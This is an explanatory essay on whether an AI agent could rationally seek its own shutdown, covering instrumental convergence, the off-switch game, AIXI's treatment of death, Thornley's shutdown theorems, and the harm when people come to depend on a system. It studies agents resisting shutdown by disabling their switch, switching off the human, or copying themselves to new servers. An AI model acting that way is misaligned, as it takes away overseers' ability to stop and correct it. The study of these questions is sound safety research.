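# Whether an AI system could rationally aim at its own shutdown, and how dependence on it would worsen the harm

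## Goals, shutdown and dependence: the basic ideas

In writing on AI safety, shutdown means stopping an AI system's operation, either temporarily or permanently. It is the simplest safeguard against a machine that misbehaves. Alan Turing mentioned it in a 1951 radio address as one way people might keep thinking machines in a subservient position, and people still ask why anyone should fear a machine that can be unplugged.

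The usual view is that a capable AI system would resist being shut down. The computer scientist Stuart Russell illustrates this with a machine whose only task is to fetch coffee. If it is switched off on the way, the coffee never arrives, so the task gives it a reason to stay on. This makes it puzzling that any machine would aim to shut down, but there are reasons one might, and some researchers now propose building machines with that aim. Such machines would do useful work before shutting down, and people might come to rely on that work.

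### Agents, rewards and goals

An *agent* is a system that picks its actions by how well they serve some goal. The AI researcher Steve Omohundro (2009) argues in *AGI-08 Talk* that the same pressures act on all such systems, whether they consist of neural networks or theorem provers. Suppose an office has a robot that brings people coffee. Its designers give each outcome a *reward*, a number that is 1 if the coffee arrives and 0 if it does not. Because the outcome of a trip is uncertain, the robot compares its options by *expected value*, which it calculates by multiplying the reward of each possible outcome by its probability and adding up the results. A route on which the coffee arrives nine times out of ten has an expected value of 0.9, so the robot ranks it above a route worth 0.8. To say that the robot "wants" to deliver coffee is shorthand for this ranking and implies no feelings.

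Economists use *utility* to mean numbers that describe how the agent itself ranks outcomes. Reward and utility can differ, since training may leave a system with a slightly different goal from the one its designers rewarded.

Omohundro expected an advanced machine to act as if it maximized expected utility, because a theorem from economics shows that an agent that doesn't is open to exploitation. Someone who prefers Memphis to New York, New York to Chicago and Chicago to Memphis will waste fuel driving in circles, and a machine that could revise its own design would remove such a flaw. The philosopher Nick Bostrom (2012), in *The Superintelligent Will*, thinks the pressure to be coherent is weaker than Omohundro suggests, because an agent with a few incoherent beliefs loses little if it never meets a clever bookmaker. So expected value describes the toy robot exactly, but is at best an approximation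 for real systems.

A *final goal* (or terminal goal) is something an agent wants for its own sake. An *instrumental goal* is something it wants only because it helps to reach another goal. For the robot, delivering coffee is the final goal and keeping its battery charged is an instrumental one. If the robot had a power cable that reached every desk, it would no longer need the battery. Bostrom gives the human example of filing a tax return, which most people have good reason to do, though nobody would say they have a drive to do it.

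### Why most goals favour staying on

Now suppose the robot has an off switch, and there is a one-in-ten chance that somebody presses it during a trip. If the robot leaves the switch alone, its expected value is 0.9, assuming nothing else can go wrong. If it disables the switch first, and loses nothing by doing so, its expected value is 1. So it disables the switch, and it would do the same if the chance were one in a million.

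In an online exchange recorded in the forum post *Debate on Instrumental Convergence between LeCun, Russell, Bengio, Zador, and More*, Russell wrote that if a robot has a button that switches off the human who might switch it off, its best plan for fetching coffee includes pressing that button. The plan doesn't depend on hatred or a desire for power. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016), an earlier formal paper that Russell co-wrote with three others, likewise attributes self-preservation to maximizing expected utility and says that it doesn't require a built-in instinct.

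Omohundro (2008), in *The Basic AI Drives*, argued that sufficiently advanced AI systems of any design will show certain tendencies unless their designers explicitly counteract them. One is self-protection, since a chess machine can't play chess when it is switched off. Bostrom refined the idea into the *instrumental convergence thesis*, which holds that many intelligent agents are likely to pursue certain things because they would raise an agent's chance of reaching its goal across a wide range of final goals and situations. These include self-preservation, keeping one's present final goals, better cognition, better technology and more resources.

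Self-preservation is on that list because it is a means to other goals. People usually value their survival for its own sake too, but Bostrom points out that an artificial agent may place no final value on its own survival and still have a reason to stay on, as long as doing so helps it achieve its goals. The strength of that reason depends on how much staying on helps, and it can weaken or disappear in several ways.

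The AI researcher Yann LeCun replied to Russell that once the robot has brought the coffee, it no longer has a motive for self-preservation and anyone can turn it off. That seems right for a robot that considers its task finished on delivery. But Bostrom describes an agent that has to make just 32 paperclips and keeps checking the count afterward, because each check slightly raises the probability that it has succeeded and it has nothing better to do. A coffee robot of that kind would keep checking the cup, so it would still have a reason to stay on.

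Resisting shutdown may also be too risky to be worthwhile. Tony Zador and LeCun had written the article under discussion, and Zador objected that a robot that attacks people runs a considerable risk of retaliation. In the office example, suppose tampering with the switch carries a 15 percent chance that someone notices and locks the robot in a cupboard before it delivers anything. Disabling the switch is now worth 0.85 and leaving it alone is worth 0.9, so the robot leaves it alone. Russell answered that switching off the human was optimal in the problem as he had defined it. He was right, and the toy problem proves that a motive can exist without anyone programming it in. How much the motive matters in a given machine depends on numbers that the toy problem leaves out.

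What an agent does also depends on what else it cares about. Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, splits Bostrom's thesis into a claim about what would help an agent achieve its goals and a claim about what agents will actually pursue. Money would help Thorstad with many of his goals, but he would not rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also values other people's welfare and the rule of law. The argument that AI systems will cause an existential catastrophe needs a still stronger claim, that agents will pursue power to the point of permanently disempowering humanity. Thorstad finds the leading arguments for that claim inadequate. His objection to the catastrophe argument is serious, but it does much less to weaken the modest claim that a coffee robot has *some* reason to stay on, which other considerations may outweigh.

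Finally, the goal may be shutdown itself. If the robot's reward is instead 1 when it is off and 0 when it is running, pressing its own switch is worth 1 and disabling the switch is worth 0. The same calculation that favored self-protection now favors shutdown. Omohundro (2016), in *The Basic AI Drives in One Sentence*, grants that his argument does not cover goals like "turning yourself off," which he calls perverse and considers irrelevant to most real systems. Russell also hedged, expecting self-preservation from machines with "more or less" any definite objective. The computer scientist Vincent Conitzer (2026), in *Shutdown Safety Valves for Advanced AI*, starts from that hedge and proposes making shutdown an AI system's primary goal.

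According to Bostrom's *orthogonality thesis*, how intelligent an agent is places almost no limit, in principle, on what its final goal can be. Even a highly intelligent system could therefore care only about the decimals of pi, or only about being off.

Bostrom allows that some combinations of intelligence and goals may not last. For example, a mind with an urgent desire to be stupid might not stay intelligent for very long. The problem is more obvious for a machine with an urgent desire to be off. It will be around for long only if a *barrier* keeps it from stopping until it has done useful work or gained a dangerous ability.

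### What exactly stops

"Off" needs more explanation for software than for a single robot in a corridor. An AI *model* is, roughly, a large file of numbers produced by training. A company can run many *copies* of one model at once, each handling a different user's request. The *service* is everything through which users reach those copies, including the servers, the network and the login page.

An operator can pause a single copy and resume it later, or delete it, while the other copies keep running. A developer can withdraw a model, which stops every copy the developer runs, though the file may stay in storage and a newer model may take over the work. A whole service can also go down, perhaps because of a fault in the login page, which stops every model on it but leaves all the files intact. If the office robots get their instructions from such a service, then in the first case one robot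 halts in the corridor, in the second the maker retires that type of robot, and in the third every robot in the building stops.

A system that can be copied may not treat the shutdown of one copy as its own end. Bostrom argues that software agents, which can make exact duplicates of themselves, need not attach much importance to the survival of any particular implementation. An agent that cares about coffee could accept the deletion of one copy if a thousand others with the same goal remain. The article *The shutdown problem* also lists copying itself to new servers as one way an agent could prevent shutdown. Copying raises a different problem for a *shutdown-seeking* system, one that tends to bring about its own shutdown. In *Shutdown-seeking AI*, Goldstein and Robinson (2024) mention the danger of a system that regards itself as identical with all its copies. The end of one copy would not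 satisfy it, and it might try to destroy the whole world to make sure that every copy was off.

It also matters whether a shutdown is temporary or permanent. In *Shutdown problem*, Yudkowsky (2016) aims for a system that suspends itself safely to disk, from which someone could presumably restart it. Goldstein and Robinson suggest defining shutdown by computation, so that a system reaches its goal when its use of computing power falls below a threshold. On its own, that definition would cover both temporary and permanent shutdowns. They warn that a system seeking a temporary shutdown might first set up cyber defences so that nobody could permanently disable it while it was off.

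In a *self-shutdown*, the system stops itself, rather than being stopped by people or an accident. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues show why a well-designed robot should treat being switched off by a person differently from being disabled by lightning, even though both leave it equally inert. In their game, the robot aims to do what is good for a human but is unsure what that is. It can act at once, switch itself off, or announce its plan and let the human decide.

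Suppose the coffee is worth +10 to the person with probability 0.7, and −10 with probability 0.3 because a doctor may have forbidden it. Acting at once has an expected value of 7 − 3 = 4, and self-shutdown is worth 0. If the robot waits, and the person switches it off exactly when the coffee would do harm, the bad outcome becomes 0 and waiting is worth 7. The robot gains by leaving the switch working because it learns from the person's decision whether the coffee would do harm. A random lightning strike that stops the robot half the time provides no such information, and only cuts the expected value of acting from 4 to 2.

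The result depends on the person choosing well. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example that an autonomous car taking an unaccompanied toddler to preschool should not show the toddler a big red off switch.

People who only use a service often cannot tell which kind of stop has occurred. They experience *unavailability*, which means that they cannot get the service, whatever the cause.

### Use and dependence

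The harm from a system becoming unavailable depends on what its users have given up while they had it. A cup of coffee took five minutes with the office kettle, and takes one with the robot. If the robot stops and the kettle is still there, a cup takes five minutes again, and the office has lost a convenience. But if the office has thrown out the kettle and turned the kitchen into a meeting room, getting a cup takes twenty minutes, to a café and back, which is worse than if nobody had ever bought the robot.

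*Dependence* is this second condition, in which users rely on a service so much that losing it leaves them worse off than if they had never adopted it. The stop adds nineteen minutes to each cup. Four of those minutes are the loss of the robot's benefit, a risk that comes with using anything useful. The other fifteen come from dependence. The kettle was a *fallback*, which means the people, procedures or other systems that can take over when a service stops. Throwing it out may not have been foolish, since the office gained a meeting room, and the drawback stayed hidden as long as the robot worked.

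The harm is greater with larger systems. According to *Confronting Catastrophic Risk* (2025), once AI is part of power grids, communication networks and the global financial system, shutting it down may be impossible without disrupting civilization. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023) contains a similar warning and adds that an AI system could acquire devoted users who would resist attempts to turn it off. Both warnings are about people who want to stop a system but can't do so without serious harm. Dependence causes the same harm when a system stops even though people want it to continue.

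An AI system that aims to shut itself down but has no way to do so may run for years and do useful work, and people may come to depend on it. Conitzer raises the possibility that it then finds a way to shut itself down.

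## Whether an agent can rationally prefer its own shutdown

If a machine does useful work for years and then switches itself off, whether it has made a mistake depends on what rationality requires of an agent. Philosophers have never agreed about that. Most of their writing on the question concerns people, under the heading of rational suicide, and only some of it applies to machines. Computer scientists and decision theorists have since studied idealized agents, whose choice about shutting down can depend on a detail as small as where zero lies on the reward scale.

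### Whether a final goal can be irrational

The view most favorable to a shutdown goal comes from the eighteenth-century philosopher David Hume, who held that reasoning can show people what is true and how to get what they want, but not what to want. In his view, a man who would rather see the whole world destroyed than have his finger scratched has made no error of reasoning, and neither has someone who chooses total ruin to spare a stranger slight discomfort. For a Humean, a final goal of being off is no more irrational than a final goal of delivering coffee.

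An office robot whose only final goal is to be off can still be criticized on several grounds. If it looks for its switch in the kitchen when the switch is in the corridor, it has a false belief. If it knows where the switch is but recharges its battery instead, for no further purpose, it has chosen its means badly. Its preferences may also be circular, like those of the driver who wastes fuel between Memphis, New York and Chicago. But a robot devoted to making coffee could make the same kinds of mistake, so none of them counts against the shutdown goal in particular.

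Decision theory, the mathematical study of choice, mostly supports Hume's view. Its axioms require preferences to be consistent with one another but don't restrict what they are about. In *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, the computer scientists Wyeth and Hutter (2025) recommend allowing as wide a class of utility functions as possible. One very simple function in that class ranks outcomes by whether the machine is off.

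Bostrom's orthogonality thesis, which is easily confused with the Humean view, is about which minds could exist, not which goals can be rationally criticized. Someone could accept that a highly intelligent machine might want only to be shut down and still think it would be irrational to want that.

Immanuel Kant thought that reason limits what an agent may aim at, and he used suicide as a test case. He imagined a man who, out of self-love, adopts the principle of shortening his life when living longer threatens more evil than satisfaction. Kant argued that this principle could not be a law of nature, because self-love is a feeling whose role is to further life, and such a law would make the same feeling destroy it.

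Kant's argument depends on a claim about the purpose of self-love. A machine that wants to be off doesn't need to have self-love, and its goal may never have had the role of keeping it running, so the contradiction doesn't arise. The argument looks weak even for humans, because there is no contradiction in a feeling that protects life in most circumstances but not all.

Kant's second argument is harder to dismiss. He held that every rational being exists as an end in itself and not merely as a means. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's article *Suicide*, Kant saw the rational will as the source of moral duty, so destroying the body that carries out the will's decisions is a practical contradiction. Because he wrote about rational beings and not only humans, the argument could in principle cover a machine. It would not cover the office robot, which ranks outcomes by a number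 and has no will of the kind Kant meant. If a future system had such a will, Kant would say it had a duty not to destroy itself, and he considered breaching a duty a failure of reason. His objection would apply only to permanent shutdown, because a system that suspends itself to disk and can restart keeps its will, as a sleeping person does.

Some philosophers in Kant's tradition try to derive limits on goals from what it is to act. On these *constitutive* accounts, agency has a built-in standard, roughly as chess has the aim of checkmate, and anyone who gave up the standard would no longer be acting. If the standard included preserving one's own agency, a final goal of ending that agency would be self-defeating. J. David Velleman is a prominent defender of a constitutive account, and the Stanford Encyclopedia also cites him for a contemporary version of Kant's view of suicide.

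It isn't clear why agency should require self-preservation. A robot that means to switch itself off has to remain an agent, keeping its beliefs in order and choosing effective means, but only until it shuts down. Similarly, a chess player who resigns has still played by the rules. Even if a constitutive account showed that a machine with this goal falls short of full agency, that would only change what we call its behavior, and we should still expect it to press the switch.

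The Humean side also faces an awkward case, devised by the philosophers Pilpel and Amsel. In it, a healthy middle-aged woman with considerable achievements, no dependents and no mental disorder ends her life because philosophical texts have persuaded her that life is meaningless. Cholbi (2011) acknowledges in *What is Wrong with “What is Wrong with Rational Suicide”* that many people would call this a bad mistake, even though her choice meets demanding conditions for rationality. If those people are right, either rationality requires more than coherence, or a choice can be a mistake without being irrational.

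A Humean can accept the second option and can also question her beliefs. Even if nothing has intrinsic value, she could still have a reason to go on, because her work and her friends could still matter to *her*. It is harder to attribute this kind of mistake to a machine whose final goal is to be off, because such a goal doesn't rest on an argument that could contain an error. Anyone who thinks the machine is irrational therefore needs something like Kant's view, and Kant's arguments apply to a machine only if it has a will like ours.

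### Comparing being off with being on

Preferring death to life also seems to require comparing the two states, and some philosophers object that nobody can. The Stanford Encyclopedia describes two versions of this objection. Devine argued that nobody knows enough about being dead to make the comparison. Cowley argued that calling the choice rational is misplaced, because a person who dies has no future to look forward to.

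Devine's version has little force for a machine whose goal concerns its own operation, because the machine does not have to imagine what being off is like. An engineer can describe the off state completely: the processor does nothing, the coffee is not made, and the file stays on the disk.

Many philosophers now accept a reply to Cowley's version. The choice is between a shorter life and a longer one, not between being alive and being dead. Richard Brandt called these alternatives "world-courses." In one course the coffee robot works for three more hours and stops, and in the other it works for six. The robot can rank these two complete histories without being there to inspect the end of either. People care about events after their deaths in the same way. The lecture notes *Matters of life and death* give the example of someone who wants to leave a large inheritance, and so has a reason to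 go on living even if sudden death would do them no harm.

The reply shows that a comparison is possible, but not that anyone makes it well. Brandt thought the rational course was the one a person would choose if they made the best use of information and took all their desires into account. Margaret Battin, whose criteria the Stanford Encyclopedia also reports, requires sound causal reasoning, a realistic view of the world and adequate information. She also requires that dying avoid future harms and accord with the person's most fundamental interests and commitments. A machine could meet the requirements about reasoning. Avoiding harm makes sense only for something that can be harmed, and a toy robot probably can't be. But shutdown would accord with the fundamental commitment of a robot that wants only to be shut down.

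These conditions are hard for people to meet. The Stanford Encyclopedia notes that suicidal impulses often pass by themselves, and that depression can lead people to misjudge probabilities and focus on present suffering instead of possible future goods. So even if suicide could be rational in principle, it doesn't follow that it is rational for most people who consider it, and the same facts support stepping in to prevent it.

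Uncertainty gives a further reason for delay. In *The option value of life*, the philosopher Burri argues that staying alive is often prudent even when a bright future looks highly unlikely, because it preserves a choice that death would remove. Suppose there is a 40 percent chance that the rest of a robot's operation will be worth 10 to it and a 60 percent chance that it will be worth −10. If it never stops, the expected value is 4 − 6 = −2, so stopping at once, worth 0, looks better. But suppose the robot can work one more day, a day worth −1 to it, learn which future it faces, and stop only if that future is bad. That plan has an expected value of 0.4 × 10 − 1 = 3.

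The calculation applies to a robot that would shut down only to avoid something bad. If a robot wants to be off for its own sake, another day of work only delays what it wants and teaches it nothing useful. Burri's point is also weaker if somebody will restart the machine when prospects improve, since a temporary shutdown preserves most of its options.

Even when the reasons favor stopping, they may not require it. Kamm (2025), in *The Rationality of Suicide*, considers whether reasons might justify suicide without making it mandatory, and whether people have a prerogative not to maximize the good in their own lives. An agent that maximizes expected value has no such latitude, because it stops whenever stopping has even slightly higher expected value than continuing. The mathematical results below concern agents of this kind.

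### Death as missing probability

*Death and Suicide in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (Martin, Everitt and Hutter, 2016) studies AIXI, a theoretical agent that Hutter introduced in 2000. Roughly, AIXI considers every environment that a computer program could generate. It gives simpler programs more weight, adjusts the weights as evidence comes in, and chooses the actions with the highest expected total future reward. No real computer could run AIXI, but it is a precise model of very general intelligence.

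AIXI takes an action at each step and then receives a *percept*, which consists of an observation and a reward. Its world model assigns a probability to each possible next percept. These probabilities can add up to less than 1 because some programs in the model stop producing output, and no general method can pick those programs out in advance and remove them. Mathematicians call a set of probabilities with this shortfall a *semimeasure*.

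Suppose that if the robot turns left, the model gives a probability of 0.6 to seeing the kitchen and 0.3 to seeing the corridor, with nothing else possible. The remaining 0.1 is missing. Martin and colleagues interpret it as the probability that the robot dies, which for them means that it receives no more percepts and takes no more actions. In general:

probability of death = 1 − (sum of the probabilities of all possible next percepts)

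They then show that this agrees with a more familiar picture of death. In this picture, the same environment has one more percept, "dead," with a reward of 0 and the missing probability of 0.1, so the probabilities now add up to 1. Once "dead" occurs, it recurs forever, whatever the agent does. This makes death an *absorbing state*, a condition the agent can never leave. According to their Theorem 5, every policy (a rule for choosing actions) has exactly the same value in both environments, because an endless run of zero rewards and the absence of any future both add nothing to the total.

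AIXI behaves as if death were worth 0, although no programmer set that value and the agent may have no explicit idea of death. Whether 0 is a good or a bad score depends on the other rewards. Martin and colleagues work this out for a version of the agent that knows the true environment from the start.

If rewards are never negative, this agent avoids any action that leads to certain, immediate death (Theorem 7). The proof assumes that at least one available action has a value other than 0. Since no reward is negative, that value must be positive, and therefore greater than the value of dying, which is 0. If all rewards are negative and a fatal action is available, the agent takes one (Theorem 8), because every way of surviving has a value below 0.

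Suppose an agent receives a reward of 0.2 at every step and *discounts* the future by a factor of 0.9, so that each step counts for nine-tenths as much as the one before. Continuing forever is worth 0.2 + 0.18 + 0.162 + ... = 0.2 ÷ (1 − 0.9) = 2. Shutdown is worth 0, so the agent prefers to continue.

If the designer now subtracts 1 from every reward the agent gets while it is alive, each step brings −0.8, and continuing is worth −0.8 ÷ 0.1 = −8. Death is still worth 0, so the agent stops. But if the designer also subtracts 1 from the reward for being dead, death becomes an endless run of −1s, worth −10. The agent then continues, because continuing is worth 2 more than death, the same margin as at the start.

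Ordinarily, adding a constant to every reward or multiplying every reward by a positive number doesn't change what an agent chooses, just as switching from Celsius to Fahrenheit doesn't change which of two days is warmer. Here the constant was added only to the steps when the agent was alive, so it acted as a penalty for staying alive. A designer who deducts a little reward every second to make a robot hurry imposes the same kind of penalty. If the robot can end the run itself and the deductions outweigh its other rewards, its best move is to stop.

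Neither theorem covers tasks that mix good and bad steps, as most real tasks do. For these, the agent has to add up the value of all future steps, much as Brandt proposed for people. With the same discount, five steps at −1 followed by +1 at every step after that are worth about 1.8, so an agent that could stop now would continue. With seven bad steps the total is about −0.4, so it would stop.

Martin and colleagues suggest that designers might use the range of rewards as a safety control, building an agent to shut itself down once it became competent enough to do so. But they warn that such an agent would itself be a safety risk, and that agents people can build may behave differently from their model.

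AIXI has to learn what environment it is in. The longer it survives, the surer it becomes that it will go on surviving, even if the danger is real, because the only event that could confirm the danger is its own death, and it can't learn from that. A simplified version of the agent might start with two equally likely hypotheses, that its actions are safe or that each step carries a one-in-ten chance of death. The chance of surviving ten dangerous steps is about 0.35, so after surviving ten steps the agent's belief in the danger drops from 50 percent to about 26 percent. After fifty steps it is about half a percent.

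Martin and colleagues prove that AIXI's estimated probability of death tends to zero along the sequence of actions it actually takes, but its beliefs about other actions can stay the same. For example, if AIXI always keeps away from a cliff edge, it gets no evidence about what would happen if it jumped, and it may go on believing that the fall would kill it.

The same arithmetic would affect an agent that was *trying* to shut down. Suppose a switch works one time in ten, but the agent initially thinks it equally likely that the switch never works. After ten failed presses, the agent would see only a 26 percent chance that the switch works at all. It might then look for another way to shut down, even though this switch would almost certainly work if the agent kept pressing it.

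### Doubts about the death interpretation

Hutter, who co-wrote the 2016 paper, has since questioned its starting point. Wyeth and Hutter know of no strong argument that missing probability tends to coincide with a chance of death. A program in AIXI's mixture may stop producing output simply because it is a poor predictor, without having predicted the agent's death.

They suggest that the missing probability could instead represent ignorance. If 0.1 is missing, the agent considers every way of spreading that 0.1 over possible futures and judges an action by the worst of them. This calculation uses the *Choquet integral*. When the lowest possible reward is 0, the worst future gives zero reward forever, so the agent assigns the same values as it would if the missing probability were the chance of death.

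In the example above, the two interpretations lead to different choices if we change the possible rewards to run from −1 to 0. Suppose the model makes no predictions after a certain action. If this silence means death, the action is worth 0, and the agent prefers it to a life worth −8. If silence means ignorance, the agent assumes the worst reward, −1, at every step, for a total of −10, so it chooses the life worth −8. Theorem 8 depends on the death interpretation.

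Wyeth and Hutter also describe a "perilous" environment where the agent can take a safe reward of 1 at each step, or a reward of 2 with a 50% chance that the interaction ends. They weight the first step by 1/2, the second by 1/4 and so on. Always playing safe is worth 1. If silence means death, always taking the risk is worth 2/3, so the agent plays safe. On the ignorance interpretation, the worst that can follow a silence is a reward of 1 per step, because no smaller reward exists. Always taking the risk is then worth 4/3, so the agent would choose it.

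The ignorance interpretation has a weakness, which its proposers admit. Not knowing what comes next doesn't by itself justify assuming the worst. They call their analysis exploratory, but their doubt still seriously weakens the idea that AIXI's mathematics contains a natural account of death.

This doubt does less damage to the reward example. A designer can write an off state into the model explicitly and give it a reward of 0, which leaves no missing probability to interpret. An agent that expects −8 from running will then choose to be off, because 0 is higher. Unsettlingly, a designer can reverse the outcome of this comparison by accident.

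### Thornley's first theorem

In *The shutdown problem*, the philosopher Elliott Thornley proves a result for a much wider class of agents than AIXI, which need not maximize expected value or have numerical rewards. He imagines an agent with a shutdown button and three options. It can *Prevent*, which makes a press less likely, *Leave* the button to the humans, or *Cause*, which makes a press more likely. The choice changes only the probability of a press, not how things go once the button is pressed or left alone.

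The theorem applies to any agent that meets six conditions:

- **Option Set Independence.** Its preference between two prospects doesn't depend on what else is on offer.
- **Backward Induction.** It predicts what it would do or get at the next step, and uses those predictions to evaluate its present actions.
- **Indifference to Attempted Button Manipulation.** It doesn't care whether it tried to influence the button, only about what else happens.
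- **Indifference between Indifference-Shifted Lotteries.** If it is indifferent between two prospects, it doesn't mind moving probability from one to the other.
- **Transitivity.** If it likes A at least as much as B, and B at least as much as C, then it likes A at least as much as C.
- **Better Chances.** It prefers A to B exactly when it prefers a higher chance of A, with B as the alternative, to a lower one.

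An agent of this kind will reliably choose Prevent if it prefers the outcome where the button stays unpressed, and Cause if it prefers the outcome where someone presses it. In outline, the proof starts from Backward Induction, by which the agent treats each action as a gamble between the two outcomes. Prevent and Cause differ from Leave only in shifting probability from one outcome to the other, and by Better Chances the agent wants the shift toward the outcome it prefers. The remaining conditions mostly make the three gambles comparable.

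For an agent that does use expected value, the result is easy to check. Let the probability of a press be 0.1 under Prevent, 0.5 under Leave and 0.9 under Cause, and let the outcome after a press be worth 4. If the unpressed outcome is worth 10, Prevent has an expected value of 0.1 × 4 + 0.9 × 10 = 9.4. The other figures follow in the same way:

| Value of the unpressed outcome | Prevent | Leave | Cause |
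|---|---:|---:|---:|
| 10 | 9.4 | 7 | 4.6 |
| 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| −10 | −8.6 | −3 | 2.6 |

The agent in the top row protects itself and the agent in the bottom row tries to get shut down, although both satisfy the same six conditions. Several of these are standard requirements of rational choice. Thornley regards Better Chances as close to a minimum requirement for acting sensibly under uncertainty, and finds it hard to see how an agent that ignored Backward Induction could be useful, since it wouldn't think even one step ahead. None of the six conditions implies that a preference for shutdown is a defect. The theorem applies symmetrically to the two preferences, as a Humean would expect.

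The middle row, where the agent has no reason to touch the button, is less common than one might hope. Thornley shows why with an agent that prefers to discover more facts. Whether its run is short or long, it discovers between zero and five facts, so there are 36 ways to pair a short run with a long one. If the agent always either prefers one option in a pair or is exactly indifferent between the two, it can be indifferent in at most six of the 36 pairs.

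Suppose an agent doesn't care about the length of a run in itself, so that a short run and a long run are equally good if they have the same number of facts. It still prefers a short run with five facts to a long run with four. If those were the two outcomes at stake, it would try to get the shutdown button pressed because it expects to do worse by continuing, not because it values being off.

The first theorem leaves out the time and effort it takes to influence a button. Thornley accounts for these in a later theorem, which shows that an agent patient enough to give up something now for a larger gain later will, in some cases, also give up something now to bring about its shutdown later. The more patient the agent is, the more it will give up.

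This framework also makes the objection about comparing existence with non-existence more precise. An agent has a *preferential gap* between two options when it prefers neither and isn't indifferent between them. Slightly improving one option would make an indifferent agent prefer it, but an agent with a gap may still prefer neither. If being on and being off were beyond comparison, an agent that respected this would have a gap between them, and the first theorem would predict neither Prevent nor Cause. The objection would then show that the agent is neutral about its own shutdown, which is a much weaker conclusion than that wanting shutdown is irrational. Thornley is exploring whether agents could be deliberately trained to have such gaps.

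### Wanting to be off and wanting to escape

In the worked examples, the value of stopping stayed the same while the value of continuing changed. Death was worth 0 whether the agent carried on or stopped, and the outcome after a press was worth 4 in every row of the table. So if an agent brings about its own shutdown, that doesn't show it values being off, because a bad enough alternative would produce the same behavior.

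Suppose two office robots both switch themselves off. The first gets a reward of −0.8 for each step it runs and 0 for each step it is off. The second gets 0 for each step it runs and 1 for each step it is off, so staying off forever is worth 10 with a discount factor of 0.9. If their owner raises the net reward for running to 0.5 per step, running forever is worth 5 to each robot. The first robot now stays on, because 5 is more than the 0 it gets for being off. The second still switches itself off, because being off is worth 10 to it, so only the second robot has shutdown as a final goal.

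Even so, the second robot would stay on if running brought it 1.5 per step, or 15 in total. It would still value being off for its own sake, as a person may value sleep but stay up for a party. An agent with a final goal of shutdown may therefore stay on if its other goals outweigh that one.

The original AIXI can resemble only the first robot. Its rewards arrive as percepts and a dead agent has no percepts, so death can never score above 0. Representing the second robot requires either adding an off state with a positive reward or letting the agent assign value to whole histories, including those that end. Wyeth and Hutter's generalized version of AIXI allows the latter.

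Their version also shows how the details of such a goal can cause problems. In their example, an agent can act once, at any step *t*, for a reward of 1 − 1/*t*. Acting at step 2 brings 0.5, acting at step 10 brings 0.9, and waiting one more step is always better. If the action is pressing its own off switch, the agent has a definite goal of shutting down but no best time to do it. Discounting the future removes the problem, because past a certain point the gain from waiting is smaller than the loss from delay.

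The human literature supports the first robot much better than the second. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia, people who choose death generally do so for some other end, such as relief from pain or the protection of others, and there seem to be no compelling examples of anyone whose overriding aim was to be dead. Brandt's comparison of longer and shorter lives and the arithmetic of negative rewards both make sense of a wish to escape a bad future. A machine that wants shutdown as an end in itself has no clear human precedent. The case for calling it rational rests on the Humean view of goals and the lack of any inconsistency in its preferences.

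The first robot will stay on if its owner removes what makes running bad, but the second has to be offered something it values more than being off. Neither remedy would suit a robot that shuts down as a means to some further goal, such as having a better machine make the coffee sooner.

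## Shutdown as a means to another goal

An office robot whose only goal is that people get their coffee does not value being off for its own sake. Switching itself off can still be its best choice if it believes that this will serve its goal better than continuing to run. The belief it needs differs from case to case, and any such belief could be false.

### Finished work

LeCun replied to Russell that a robot has no motive for self-preservation once it has delivered the coffee, but this alone doesn't give it a motive to stop. Gallow's *Instrumental Divergence* describes an agent whose only goal is to bring someone a quart of milk from the store as soon as possible. Once the milk is in the fridge, the agent would have no preference between running and not running, so even a small disadvantage to running would make it prefer not to run.

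Suppose a robot gets 1 point for delivering a cup and loses 0.01 points for each extra hour it uses electricity. It could spend an extra hour checking the cup, as Bostrom's paperclip counter would. If the check raises the probability of success by 0.001, it adds 0.001 points to the robot's expected score, but the electricity takes away 0.01, so the robot shuts down. If there were no penalty for using electricity, the robot would keep checking.

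A coffee-making robot would shut itself down as a means to its goal only if it believed that the drawbacks of running longer outweighed the benefits. It would also have to believe that nobody will order another cup, or that someone will restart it if they do. A robot with a standing duty to supply the office can rarely believe this, because its task is never finished.

### A better successor

Now suppose the manufacturer delivers a newer robot, but the office has only one charging point. The old robot gets the coffee there 90 percent of the time, and the new one would manage 98 percent. If both have the goal that coffee arrives, the old robot should switch itself off, provided it believes that the new robot shares its goal, is better at achieving it, and can't work while the old one is running. The last condition wouldn't hold if the office had a second charging point, because both robots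 could then work.

The belief about the shared goal is the hard one to justify. In *AI Will Not Want to Self-Improve*, Salib (2024) argues that an AI system has the same reasons as people to fear a more capable AI system. ("Fear" can be a metaphor here for how a goal-directed system would act.) In one of Salib's examples, an AI that makes paper clips builds a more powerful system to collect steel, and the new system starts taking apart the hardware the first AI runs on.

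Copying the goal exactly may not help. If the original's goal counts only the paper clips it makes itself, the copy's goal counts only the clips the copy makes, and the two compete for steel. The original could give both systems a single shared score, but Salib thinks AIs trying to align their successors mostly face the same difficulties as humans, even when a system improves itself by rewriting its own code.

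Salib writes about systems that could create their own successors, but a system that has to make way for one that people built also faces doubt about whether its successor shares its goal. Suppose the old robot delivers coffee with probability 0.9, and the new one with probability 0.98 if it shares the old robot's goal but never if it has the wrong goal. The old robot should then step aside only if the probability that the new one shares its goal is above 0.9 ÷ 0.98, or about 92 percent. If the old robot delivered only half the time, the threshold would fall to about 51 percent. A robot that gets credit only for coffee it delivers *itself* should never step aside for this reason, however good its successor is.

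### Corruption and misuse

A robot may also switch itself off because it expects to become harmful. Suppose it thinks there is a 0.3 probability that an intruder will reprogram it tonight to pour coffee over the computers, which it values at −20. It values an undisturbed night's work at 5. The expected value of staying on all night is 0.7 × 5 − 0.3 × 20 = −2.5, so the robot does better by switching off at dusk. The calculation is the same if the intruder would give the robot orders it will obey instead of reprogramming it.

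Here the robot must believe that the harm it would do in the wrong hands outweighs the good it would otherwise do, and that no less drastic precaution, such as a locked door, would work. It must also believe that being off will protect it, which is doubtful because an intruder who can reprogram a robot can probably turn it back on.

Philosophers disagree about whether rationality requires an agent to prevent changes to its goals. *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence* (Southan, Ward and Semler, 2025) argues that it doesn't. Instrumental rationality requires an agent to take the means to its goals. Once an agent has dropped a goal, it no longer has that goal, so it hasn't failed to take the means to any goal it has. The argument is about goal preservation, not self-preservation, but it bears on a robot that would shut down to keep its goal intact.

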